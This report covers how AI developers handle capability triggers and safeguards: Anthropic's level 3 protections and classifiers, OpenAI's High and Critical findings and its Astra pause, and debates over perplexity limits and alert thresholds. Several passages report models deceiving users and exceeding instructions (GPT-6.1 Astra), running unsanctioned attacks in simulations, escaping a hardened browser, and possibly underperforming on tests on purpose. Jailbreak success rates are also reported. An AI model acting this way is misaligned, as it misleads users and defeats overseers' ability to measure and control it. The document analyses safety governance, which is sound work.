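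Volkswagen could dispute why its cars emitted 35 times the limit, but it had little room to dispute that they did. AI capability has no agreed unit of measurement like those for car emissions. Even if a model is given a second, harder test of whether it could coach a novice through making a weapon, its developer can argue that the test measures something else. Similarly, METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's research had sped up left room for argument about the baseline.

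Total pollution depends on how cars perform on average, so monitoring ordinary driving reveals most of what matters. An AI trigger, however, usually concerns the most that a skilled and determined attacker could get out of a model. Millions of ordinary conversations might include no such attempt, and so would provide little evidence of what would happen if somebody tried.

Outsiders also have less control when they test an AI model than when they test a car. Thompson and colleagues could take a car up a mountain without involving its manufacturer. Someone testing a leading AI model usually has to send requests to the company's servers, where the company can see them and can change the model or its filters at any time. Outsiders can test a model as freely as a car only if its weights are published.

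Hacking is the AI capability that comes closest to having a road test, because a model either breaks into a system or does not. A successful break-in shows that the model has the ability, whatever the developer's own tests found, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was in effect an accidental road test, and it showed OpenAI that it had underestimated its model. It also harmed another company, and nobody could responsibly run the equivalent test for biological weapons.

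## Why developers sometimes apply safeguards before a trigger is proven

OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra in August 2026 without yet having proof that the model had reached the Critical trigger. This was precautionary activation, or applying a trigger's safeguards while it is uncertain whether the model has reached the trigger. Anthropic and OpenAI have done this several times since May 2025. A company that only wanted to avoid triggers would not do this, so these cases help show how strong the incentive to avoid them is and what can outweigh it.

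### Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Anthropic's weapons trigger covered any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Early that year the company judged that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the trigger to need only baseline (level 2) safeguards. But the model had improved on some substitute tasks, and Anthropic expected its successors to come close to the trigger soon. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to give its next most advanced model level 3 safeguards even if it was still unsure the model needed them. It wanted the safeguards ready before they became compulsory, and it expected to need practice running them.

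That model was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. It clearly beat Sonnet 3.7 on some weapons-related tasks, including virus acquisition, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. None of this showed that it could coach a novice through making a weapon. But Anthropic's policy used a rule-out standard, and the company could no longer show that the model was far enough below the trigger.

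Anthropic added classifiers to block dangerous exchanges. In its announcement, it also described more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the model's weights. Another control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which would slow a thief because the weights are a very large file.

The classifiers needed "moderate" extra computing power, blocked some harmless requests, and took a lot of staff time. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the work involved many departments, and he is unsure whether it was worth the effort. By February 2026, Anthropic was describing the burden on its operations as reasonable.

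Anthropic had also kept the task manageable. Its classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, although the trigger covered three other kinds. The security standard, which Anthropic narrowed that month, excluded theft by employees with access to the systems that process the weights. Karnofsky recalls that some staff had thought level 3 required preventing even this kind of theft, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. He thinks the company probably met the narrower standard even without its limits on outgoing data.

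Anthropic reserved the right to return to level 2 if Opus 4 turned out to be below the trigger. Nine months later, after a controlled trial, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, but it had kept the safeguards and was continuing to improve them.

### OpenAI's High models

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, an assistant that can browse the web and operate a virtual computer. It was the first product OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI said in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It treated the model as High anyway because earlier models had already been close to that level, and a series of small improvements could bring a model there without any one of them looking decisive.

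The test results were mixed. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the model ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier o3 averaged 1.5. The model did no better than earlier models on a test of virology problems and remained below the typical expert on a test of laboratory protocols. Seven experts each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse dangerous requests. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience, but that beginners would still lack practical skills. Its mistakes could set even semi-experienced people back by months. The evidence was therefore weakest on whether the model could help novices, which is what the High trigger concerns.

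OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for help with weapons and to withhold detailed practical help on biology that could be used for good or harm. Automated monitors checked all of the agent's traffic, and OpenAI could ban users who sought dangerous material. These safeguards also burdened legitimate biologists, for whom OpenAI was still building a vetted access programme. That August, OpenAI applied the same safeguards to GPT-5's reasoning model, again as a precaution (OpenAI, 2025), and it later applied them to other models in the series.

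OpenAI first treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. In November 2025 it had judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, to be below High, though it expected hacking abilities to keep improving rapidly. It also placed the next version, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass all three of OpenAI's warning tests, which cover finding and exploiting flaws, attacking a whole network, and doing so consistently. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it solved 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. But OpenAI considers passing the three tests necessary, not sufficient, for High, and the model solved none of the harder attack scenarios set by the testing company Irregular.

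OpenAI activated the safeguards because it could not rule out High capability. It monitored conversations, routed some risky requests to a weaker model, and required frequent users of the most sensitive functions to verify their identity. It later treated GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna as High in both hacking and biology (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI's activation of safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex may have been incomplete. Once a model reaches High capability in cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework also calls for safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. Fortune (2026) reported that The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law by releasing the model without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

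### Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra one day after reaching that conclusion, and only days after the tests that prompted it (OpenAI, 2026). Over the next three and a half weeks, it gathered much stronger evidence. *Path to Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, which runs web pages' code in Chrome. Astra did far better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

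This is the clearest case of later evidence justifying the precaution. The slowdown also delayed training runs and required resources for monitoring, and a significant number of jobs involving Astra were still on hold on 18 August while OpenAI moved them to more secure systems. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

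In late September OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, though no capability trigger was involved. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what users asked without checking back (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks that a model carries out without human help (Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Exceeding instructions is especially risky on such tasks because nobody is watching each step.

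### Affordable safeguards and uncertain tests

The payoff model can show when acting early makes commercial sense. A developer that applies the safeguards without waiting for a test pays C for certain, which is cheaper than testing first when

C < (k + p·(1 − d)·(L + qF)) / (1 − p·d)

Acting early must also cost less than doing nothing, which costs p·(L + qF). Using the earlier invented figures, the table shows the highest cost, in millions of dollars, at which acting early is still the developer's cheapest choice.

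| Chance that the model is past the trigger | Test detects 80% of crossings | Test detects 20% of crossings |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22 | 56 |
| 70% | 75 | 136 |
| 90% | 146 | 180 |

A developer may find it cheapest to apply safeguards without further debate if it already suspects that its model has crossed a capability threshold and its tests are unlikely to settle the question. But if the safeguards cost 400, it would never apply them, however sure it was of the crossing, because leaving the model without them would cost it only 200.

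The 2025 cases fit this pattern. Anthropic and OpenAI each thought their models were close to a capability threshold, but their tests could not settle whether the models had crossed it. Anthropic had begun preparing safeguards after Sonnet 3.7, and OpenAI's biology safeguards built on more than a year of work, so neither had to hold back a finished model for months to develop them.

Whether safeguards are ready may also affect whether a developer decides that a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI put o3 below High in April 2025 and treated ChatGPT agent as High three months later, although it called the improvement incremental and SecureBio found the two roughly equal on tasks that did not require combining many sources. The small gains may have finally added up, or a precautionary finding may have become easier to make once the safeguards were ready. The public record is consistent with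 both explanations, but if the second is right, some models near the threshold went without safeguards because the safeguards were not finished.

Safeguards may be easy to activate because a company was concerned enough to develop them in advance. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to tricks without its policy. A company that prepares because it expects to reach a trigger is responding to the rule as its designers intended, even if activating the safeguards is then easy.

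Developers behaved differently when safeguards were too expensive or would not work. In August 2025, OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High in biology but judged gpt-oss, whose weights it published the same week, to be below High. Test results supported the judgment on gpt-oss, but both decisions also suited OpenAI's commercial interests, since most safeguards for High models do not work on a model that anyone can download.

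The same contrast appears within Anthropic, which applied level 3 safeguards early but rewrote its policy when the next level appeared to require a pause. Karnofsky calls the level 3 protections against attempts to trick the model ambitious but achievable, and the next level's goals not close to achievable. Anthropic's November 2026 finding on automated research also relied on expectation instead of proof, but the company made it only after dropping its implied promise to pause.

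Google DeepMind's November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro concluded that the model had reached none of the company's critical capability levels, although it had passed the alert threshold for hacking, a lower mark meant to give early warning. Three months later, OpenAI activated its safeguards in response to a similar warning about GPT-5.3-Codex. The companies use different tests and define their levels differently, so both findings may be right. Google DeepMind also has less to gain from a low finding, because the security levels in its framework are only recommendations. The comparison mainly shows how much depends on whether a company treats a warning as grounds for safeguards or for further judgment.

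### Rules, scandal and staff

Anthropic's rule-out standard helps explain why it acted on Opus 4, but the company had decided to use level 3 safeguards for its next top model before it had that model's results. The standard also did not prevent Anthropic from using a disputed survey to rule out a research threshold for Opus 4.6. It seems to have worked best when Anthropic was already willing to comply. OpenAI said it was being precautionary when it treated ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex as High capability.

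Fear of breaking AI laws cannot explain the earliest cases, because the Californian and EU duties on developers began only after Anthropic had activated level 3 and OpenAI had launched ChatGPT agent. Developers could always face ordinary lawsuits after a disaster, but declaring a model High can also create legal risk. The Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI left out High safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex depended on OpenAI's own designation of the model as High.

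Fear of scandal fits Astra better. On 25 July 2026, 13 days before OpenAI's announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts thought OpenAI might already have passed its own red lines. After the break-in at Hugging Face, another incident involving a model OpenAI had failed to restrict would have been very hard to explain. In the payoff model, the break-in raised both L and q. It also lowered the extra cost of acting, because OpenAI had to rebuild its testing environments anyway.

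Staff departures could also have contributed to OpenAI's decision to pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and two other people who had led safety or alignment teams had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have followed without a pause. Freedman is an outsider, and nobody has shown that the departures caused the decision. But losing skilled researchers hurts an AI company, and those who leave can explain their reasons in public, so staff can penalize a company in ways that regulators cannot.

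### Concern and publicity

Some evidence of sincere concern comes from employees' statements. Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that releasing ChatGPT agent without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*). Such statements are easy for a company to make and support its decision, so they are weak evidence on their own.

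OpenAI's actions are better evidence that developers sometimes do more than the minimum. Before launching ChatGPT agent, OpenAI also added protections against experts who might use the model to make known biological threats, although its High trigger covers only help for novices. A company doing the minimum would have had no reason to add them. Anthropic's early start on level 3 safeguards is similar but weaker evidence, because the company expected to need them soon anyway.

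A warning that a model is dangerous can also be good advertising. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, chief executive Sam Altman called the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI was much less certain in the system card. Altman's version was simpler and made the model sound more powerful, which would appeal to customers who want an expert programmer.

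Publicity is a poor explanation for OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Hacking ability can attract buyers, but few people want an assistant that deceives them and exceeds its instructions. OpenAI also lost a new product the day before its annual developer event. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, expected people to dismiss the cancellation as a stunt, but noted that users were promising to switch to Anthropic and that investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of safety problems. A reputation for caution may still help a company preparing to sell shares, but OpenAI would have found less damaging ways to earn one.

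### The expensive exceptions

Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra are the hardest cases to explain by saying that the safeguards were a manageable burden. OpenAI slowed Astra while a leading competitor kept going. Days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic had said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its own safeguards. OpenAI therefore could not count on its rivals to slow down too.

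The slowdown hurt OpenAI less than it might have, because it lasted less than a month and ended with a model that OpenAI judged safe enough to sell. OpenAI also had little to gain from a finding of "below Critical", because the evidence was strong enough that the finding might soon have been overturned. Outsiders can check a model's hacking ability more easily than its ability to help with weapons, and OpenAI had planned to have government agencies and safety organisations test the model.

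OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that it will sometimes accept a commercial loss. No published capability trigger forced the decision, and a model's tendency to deceive is easier to dispute than a successful break-in. The loss was limited, though, because OpenAI still had a new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, which had been on sale for less than four weeks. It also planned to build future versions on the same underlying model, which preserved most of its investment. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the gap in its schedule was at most about two months.

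OpenAI also kept selling GPT-6 Astra, although on the day of the cancellation the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the model had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model often seemed to recognise that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret. OpenAI would have lost existing customers and revenue by withdrawing it, whereas it had given up only expected sales by cancelling GPT-6.1.

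## Lowering the cost of a trigger: ready safeguards and shared rules

Developers have mostly acted early on a trigger when its safeguards were affordable, which suggests two ways to reduce avoidance. A developer can build safeguards before it needs them, so that tripping the trigger does not delay the release of a finished model. Developers can also accept the same rules as their rivals, so that a company that complies does not lose customers to one that doesn't. In the payoff model, lost customers made up most of the difference between costs of 400 and 50.

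### Anthropic's classifiers, from research to production

The safeguard with the fullest public record is the set of classifiers that Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025) describes the method. Anthropic's researchers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden content, had a language model generate example conversations from it, and trained classifiers on the examples. One classifier screens users' messages, and another screens the model's answers as it writes them. Outside testers worked for more than 3,000 hours on an early version without finding a universal jailbreak, a single trick that gets full answers to most forbidden questions. But that version refused far too many harmless requests.

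An improved version of the classifiers cut the success rate of a large set of machine-written attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model, close to the 20% OpenAI estimates for monitoring Astra. When Anthropic put a demonstration online in February 2025, four participants got through all eight of its forbidden questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Three months later, Anthropic put classifiers of this kind into production with Claude Opus 4.

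*Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) describes a safeguard in which a lightweight check screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more computing power and reads the question and answer together. This took about one-fortieth of the computing power of running a full classifier on everything, and it refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as those of an unprotected model. These are Anthropic's own figures, and the average refusal rate doesn't show differences between customers, such as biologists, who ask many more borderline questions than others. Still, the computing power needed for the safeguard fell sharply within a year without the safeguard becoming obviously weaker.

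Building a good classifier was only part of the work. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that engineers had to fit the classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep updating both. Other staff handled complaints about blocked requests and decided who got exemptions. Companies that sell Anthropic's models on their own platforms had to run the same classifiers. Many of these people had other priorities and their own ideas about what was dangerous, so the Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with the departments to coordinate them.

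According to Karnofsky, researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the framework created pressure to resist jailbreaks. Publishing a report on the safeguards also made them harder to weaken, because staff who wanted a change knew the company would have to explain it in the next update.

### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Karnofsky concluded that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable, just as a runner will finish faster by trying for a personal record than for a world record. Anthropic had based its earlier goals on what would make the risk low, without asking whether anyone could meet them. For the level after the classifiers, he saw staff choosing between long shots that would probably waste effort and small improvements made in the hope that the deadline was far off.

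Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) applies his idea. It lists dated goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, and Anthropic says it will report whether it meets them. Missing a goal would "reflect poorly" on the company, a phrase Williams and Freund quote, but would not oblige it to delay a model. The table shows the goals Anthropic had closed by 19 October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026).

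| Goal | Target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished 29 March; Anthropic then decided against a follow-up goal |
| Start one to three experimental security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
| Study what extreme security would require | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | "Broadly achieved", without the planned work on physical security |
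| Prototype a check that outputs come from the right model | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Declared met on 8 July |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly done; retired on 19 October |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside hunters do | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |

The last goal had the clearest test. Anthropic built an automated system to attack its biological weapons classifiers and compared it with people competing for cash rewards. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. The system took one or two days, while the reward programmes ran for weeks or months. This means Anthropic can find holes faster than before, but it doesn't show that the classifiers have fewer of them.

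Anthropic came closest to missing its constitution goal. It kept the constitution public and up to date, but tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data, because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. It then withdrew the goal while it reconsidered which alignment goals work best. Dropping a redundant check is sensible, and Anthropic disclosed all of this, but it also judged its own results.

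The more serious problem is that Anthropic's safeguards were not ready when it tripped the automated research trigger. Its main obligation at that threshold is to pursue the relevant Roadmap goals. It declared the threshold met on 10 November 2026, but its goal of recording and monitoring all critical AI development work isn't due until 1 January 2027, and its broad security upgrade isn't due until July. Because Anthropic declared the crossing on the basis of expected progress, it still had some time to finish these safeguards.

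### What preparation cannot make cheap

Preparation works less well against the best-funded state hackers. RAND considers its top security level unachievable without government help, and Karnofsky saw no quick way to stop such attackers short of a pause.

One of Anthropic's Roadmap projects tests how staff would work on networks cut off from the outside. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that such networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototypes and begun measuring how much they slowed work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. This progress was faster than it expected, but moving a whole company's research onto such networks would be a much larger step.

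An achievable target can also lead a developer to work on the wrong things. Karnofsky worries that Anthropic's focus on the theft of model weights, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems, led it to neglect many small, unglamorous security improvements. The later security goal is partly an attempt to make up for this.

When a safeguard slows a developer down, working on it early won't make it much less of a burden. The developer can bear the delay only if rivals slow down too.

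### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI propose limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but it has not said where the first limit should be or how a developer would pass.

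OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a measure a week earlier. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a huge body of writing. If the model gives the pieces of a test text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were always guessing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers also call the logarithm of perplexity "pretraining loss".

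Pachocki published OpenAI's results for 13 models, measured on a fixed set of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Pachocki admitted that publishing the results would help competitors see where OpenAI stood.

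Perplexity is attractive as a shared threshold because anyone with access to the model and the test text can calculate it, without judging whether a novice could follow the model's advice or what a survey respondent meant.

### The dispute over perplexity

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but gave three drawbacks to using loss as a limit.

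A limit based on loss ignores reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The Chinese news site ifeng reports that GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5 on a combined capability score that Kaplan uses, although their losses were almost the same. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, compared with o3's 149. A limit set between their losses would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, and let o3 through. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity although OpenAI released them almost three years apart.

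Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can worsen its model's score while giving up almost nothing. Suppose a developer trains its model to reserve a tenth of its probability, at every step, for a symbol that never appears in the test text. The probabilities of all the other symbols fall by a tenth, so log-perplexity rises by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. If OpenAI's scale uses natural logarithms, that would hide about eight months of progress at the 2026 rate, or almost five years at the earlier one. The model loses no capability, because the developer can discard the symbol and scale the other probabilities back up.

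An auditor would catch that trick. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) describe an even cruder one in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, in which a model never produces the letter Z and so has infinite perplexity on any text containing it. They worry more about changes with a plausible purpose, such as a new way of splitting text into pieces, or training the model to predict several pieces at once. Auditors would need to read the training methods and data, and perhaps train the model further to recover hidden ability, so using perplexity does not remove the elicitation problem.

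Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to teach models unwanted behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. A developer could therefore respect the limit and end up with a more dangerous model.

It is uncertain how much a limit would slow progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that among open-weight models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models behave similarly, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown would probably be smaller, since companies would move staff and computing power to work the limit didn't cover. They would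 also keep finding better pretraining methods, and could use them all at once if the limit were lifted or someone broke it.

Larsen and colleagues support the proposal despite these problems. They expect people to notice the worst gaming and think companies could extend a basic standard later. They also want an outside party to judge compliance, which Pachocki's proposal does not provide for, and a limit on research into better pretraining methods.

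Kaplan would also track models' overall capability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are more closely tied to the danger, but developers have more room to dispute them. Anthropic and METR could not say with confidence whether the speedup was above or below 2. Perplexity is precise but measures something narrower, so it seems more useful as one of several measures than as the rule itself.

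### Legislation and antitrust

Even with a perfect measure, each company would have a reason to cheat. A common limit may even increase the reward, because a developer that secretly passes it takes customers from every rival that stopped. European carmakers faced a similar temptation, since gaming the fuel test was most profitable when competitors were honest.

A voluntary agreement among rivals may also violate American antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade. A pact to delay better products resembles such a restraint, and rivals may not be able to defend it on the ground that competition is dangerous. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard the case of an engineering society that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that the society could not justify the ban by claiming that competition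 itself was harmful.

The suspicion is reasonable, because competitors cooperating on safety can agree to do less. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler over systems that clean nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. The companies had the technology to clean better than the law required, but agreed not to compete on doing so.

AI companies can reduce their antitrust risk by agreeing only on tests and disclosure, or by adopting limits separately. Kaplan says each company could adopt Pachocki's idea individually. But courts can infer an agreement from companies' behaviour, and public invitations to act together could count as evidence. The companies have also agreed to set safety standards under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to a statement by Altman that Mowshowitz quotes. Such an accord does not by itself exempt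 them from antitrust law.

Legislation would solve this more cleanly, because a company that obeys a law isn't conspiring with anyone, and companies may lobby for a law together. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five elements for an American law: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without people, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. The auditors and evaluators matter most for avoidance, since they could check whether a company was below a common limit. OpenAI has also asked governments to set shared safety bars for when development should slow or stop.

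A national law would not bind foreign developers, so Amodei also wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. He considers a complete halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable. Until a law exists, he relies partly on competition to spread good practice. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in it.

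Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safeguards can keep up. The company made this commercial sacrifice after dropping its earlier promise to pause. But a pause on general release does not stop a company from using its models for its own research.

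### Whether cheap safeguards are weak ones

One objection to both approaches is that a safeguard may be cheap because it does little. A developer's willingness to declare a crossing would not show whether this is so. In the payoff model, a developer whose safeguard costs 50 would test honestly even if the safeguard stopped only 10% of the harm instead of 90%, although the stronger safeguard is worth about 16 times as much to society.

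Mowshowitz sees nothing in Anthropic's Roadmap likely to constrain the company in an important way. Anthropic's promise to keep its safeguards at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers supports that criticism, because the company set this standard before it had the cheaper and apparently stronger version. Karnofsky openly wants as much risk reduction as possible for each unit of "business pain". He argues that very burdensome demands provoke a backlash against safety work generally. He also finds that lawmakers are much more willing to require what companies already do, so a cheap practice at one company could become a legal requirement for all.

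That is a good reason to develop less burdensome safeguards, but it could also make the law only as strict as the industry finds comfortable. The classifiers are reassuring because Anthropic measured both the burden they impose and their resistance to attack. A safeguard has become more efficient if its burden falls and outsiders find it no easier to defeat. If its burden falls because the company has narrowed what it covers, as Anthropic did with insider theft in May 2025, the safeguard provides less protection.

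Common limits need a similar check, because companies could agree on a line that none of them expects to reach soon. Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education technology, dismissed OpenAI's proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. His criticism is premature while the first limit is unknown, but outsiders will be able to judge that limit from the published trends. OpenAI would reach a limit set 0.05 below its latest log-perplexity in about four months at the 2026 rate, compared with more than two years at the rate of the previous four years.

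## Alert thresholds and safety buffers

Safeguards take months to build, so a developer that wants them ready in time needs warning before a model reaches a trigger. An alert threshold is a test score set below the dangerous level to give this warning. The gap between that score and the dangerous level is the safety buffer. Google DeepMind (2024) built its first framework around this idea, promising to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical level.

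### Calculating a buffer

Suppose testers score models on a scale where 50 is the dangerous level. An alert at 50 would come too late for three reasons. Scores vary by chance, because testers use only a sample of the possible tasks and a model's answers differ between runs. Scores also understate what the model could do with better elicitation. The developer's models will also improve before the next round of tests.

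Say that the tests understate ability by 8 points, that ability may grow by 4 points before the next round, and that the standard error (the typical size of the chance variation) is 5. The developer accepts a 5% risk of missing a model that is about to become dangerous. It then has to allow 1.645 standard errors, or 8.2 points, because a score falls further than that below its average only 5% of the time. The alert threshold is therefore

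50 − 8 − 4 − 8.2 = 29.8

A model with a true ability of 46 would reach 50 by the next round. It scores 38 on average, which is 8.2 points above the alert threshold, so it sets off the alert 95% of the time. But weaker models often set it off too.

| True ability now | Ability by the next round | Chance of setting off the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 34 | 6% |
| 35 | 39 | 29% |
| 40 | 44 | 67% |
| 46 | 50 | 95% |

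A model at 40 sets off the alert about two times in three, although it would reach only 44 by the next round. If the alert triggered the full obligation, the developer would often pay for safeguards that its model did not yet need. If the alert requires only more testing and preparation, the early warning is useful, because at 4 points a round the developer's models would take two and a half rounds to reach 50, which could be enough time to build the safeguards.

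A more accurate second test can filter out many of the early alarms. If it understates ability by only 2 points and has a standard error of 2.5, its line is 50 − 2 − 4 − 4.1 = 39.9. Assuming the errors in the two tests are independent, the model at 40 would cross both lines only about 15% of the time, and the model at 46 about 90% of the time.

The elicitation gap is the least reliable number in the calculation. If the first test understates ability by 14 points instead of 8, the model at 46 averages 32 and fails to trigger the alert one time in three. Running more tests of the same kind would make this worse. Halving the standard error would raise the alert threshold to 33.9, and the model would then fail to trigger the alert 78% of the time, because the wider allowance for chance had partly offset the error in the gap. A model could also widen the gap by deliberately underperforming. Google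 DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers deliberate underperformance in its assessment of weapons risks.

### Guard bands in industrial measurement

Engineers who measure physical parts use a similar margin, called a guard band. Suppose a shaft must be no wider than 50 millimetres and the gauge can be wrong by 0.02 millimetres. The factory ships only shafts that measure 49.98 millimetres or less. This means throwing away some good shafts, most of which the factory could save by buying a better gauge.

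Under ISO 14253-1, an international standard for checking manufactured parts, whoever makes a claim about a part, whether supplier or customer, must prove it by a margin larger than the measurement uncertainty. A supplier who claims that a shaft meets its limit, for example, must show a measurement that is inside the limit by more than that uncertainty. Under a rule-out standard, an AI developer is in the supplier's position and must show that a model's measured capability is below the threshold by more than the uncertainty.

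A guard band covers only measurement error. A laboratory can find the size and direction of a gauge's errors by checking it against a block of known size, but nobody has an AI model of known dangerous ability to check the tests against. A guard band also doesn't account for changes after testing, and people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

### Anthropic's buffer and what replaced it

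Under its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic aimed to have its tests trigger an alert when a model's effective computing power was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. It tested after every fourfold increase, so a model just under the alert threshold at one test could grow fourfold before the next and still be a factor of 1.5 short of danger. That remaining buffer had to cover measurement error, some of the elicitation gap and any training that continued during testing. Anthropic accounted for the rest of the elicitation gap by defining the dangerous level to include anything a model could do after further work costing up to 1% as much as its training.

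To turn the factor of six into a test score, Anthropic planned to test models acting on their own with tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours, budgeting roughly $1,000 for each attempt. The alert would go off if the model passed half the tasks. Anthropic called this a conservative choice that put the buffer into practice, but it did not derive the 50% figure from the factor of six.

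When a model passed the alert under this policy, Anthropic would activate the next level's security measures if they were ready. Otherwise, it would pause training and analyse the risk. It could resume without the new measures only if it found that the test had been too cautious, wrote a new one and got the board to approve the change. The buffer therefore made much of the obligation apply earlier without reducing it, so an unprepared developer had almost as much reason to avoid the alert as the trigger.

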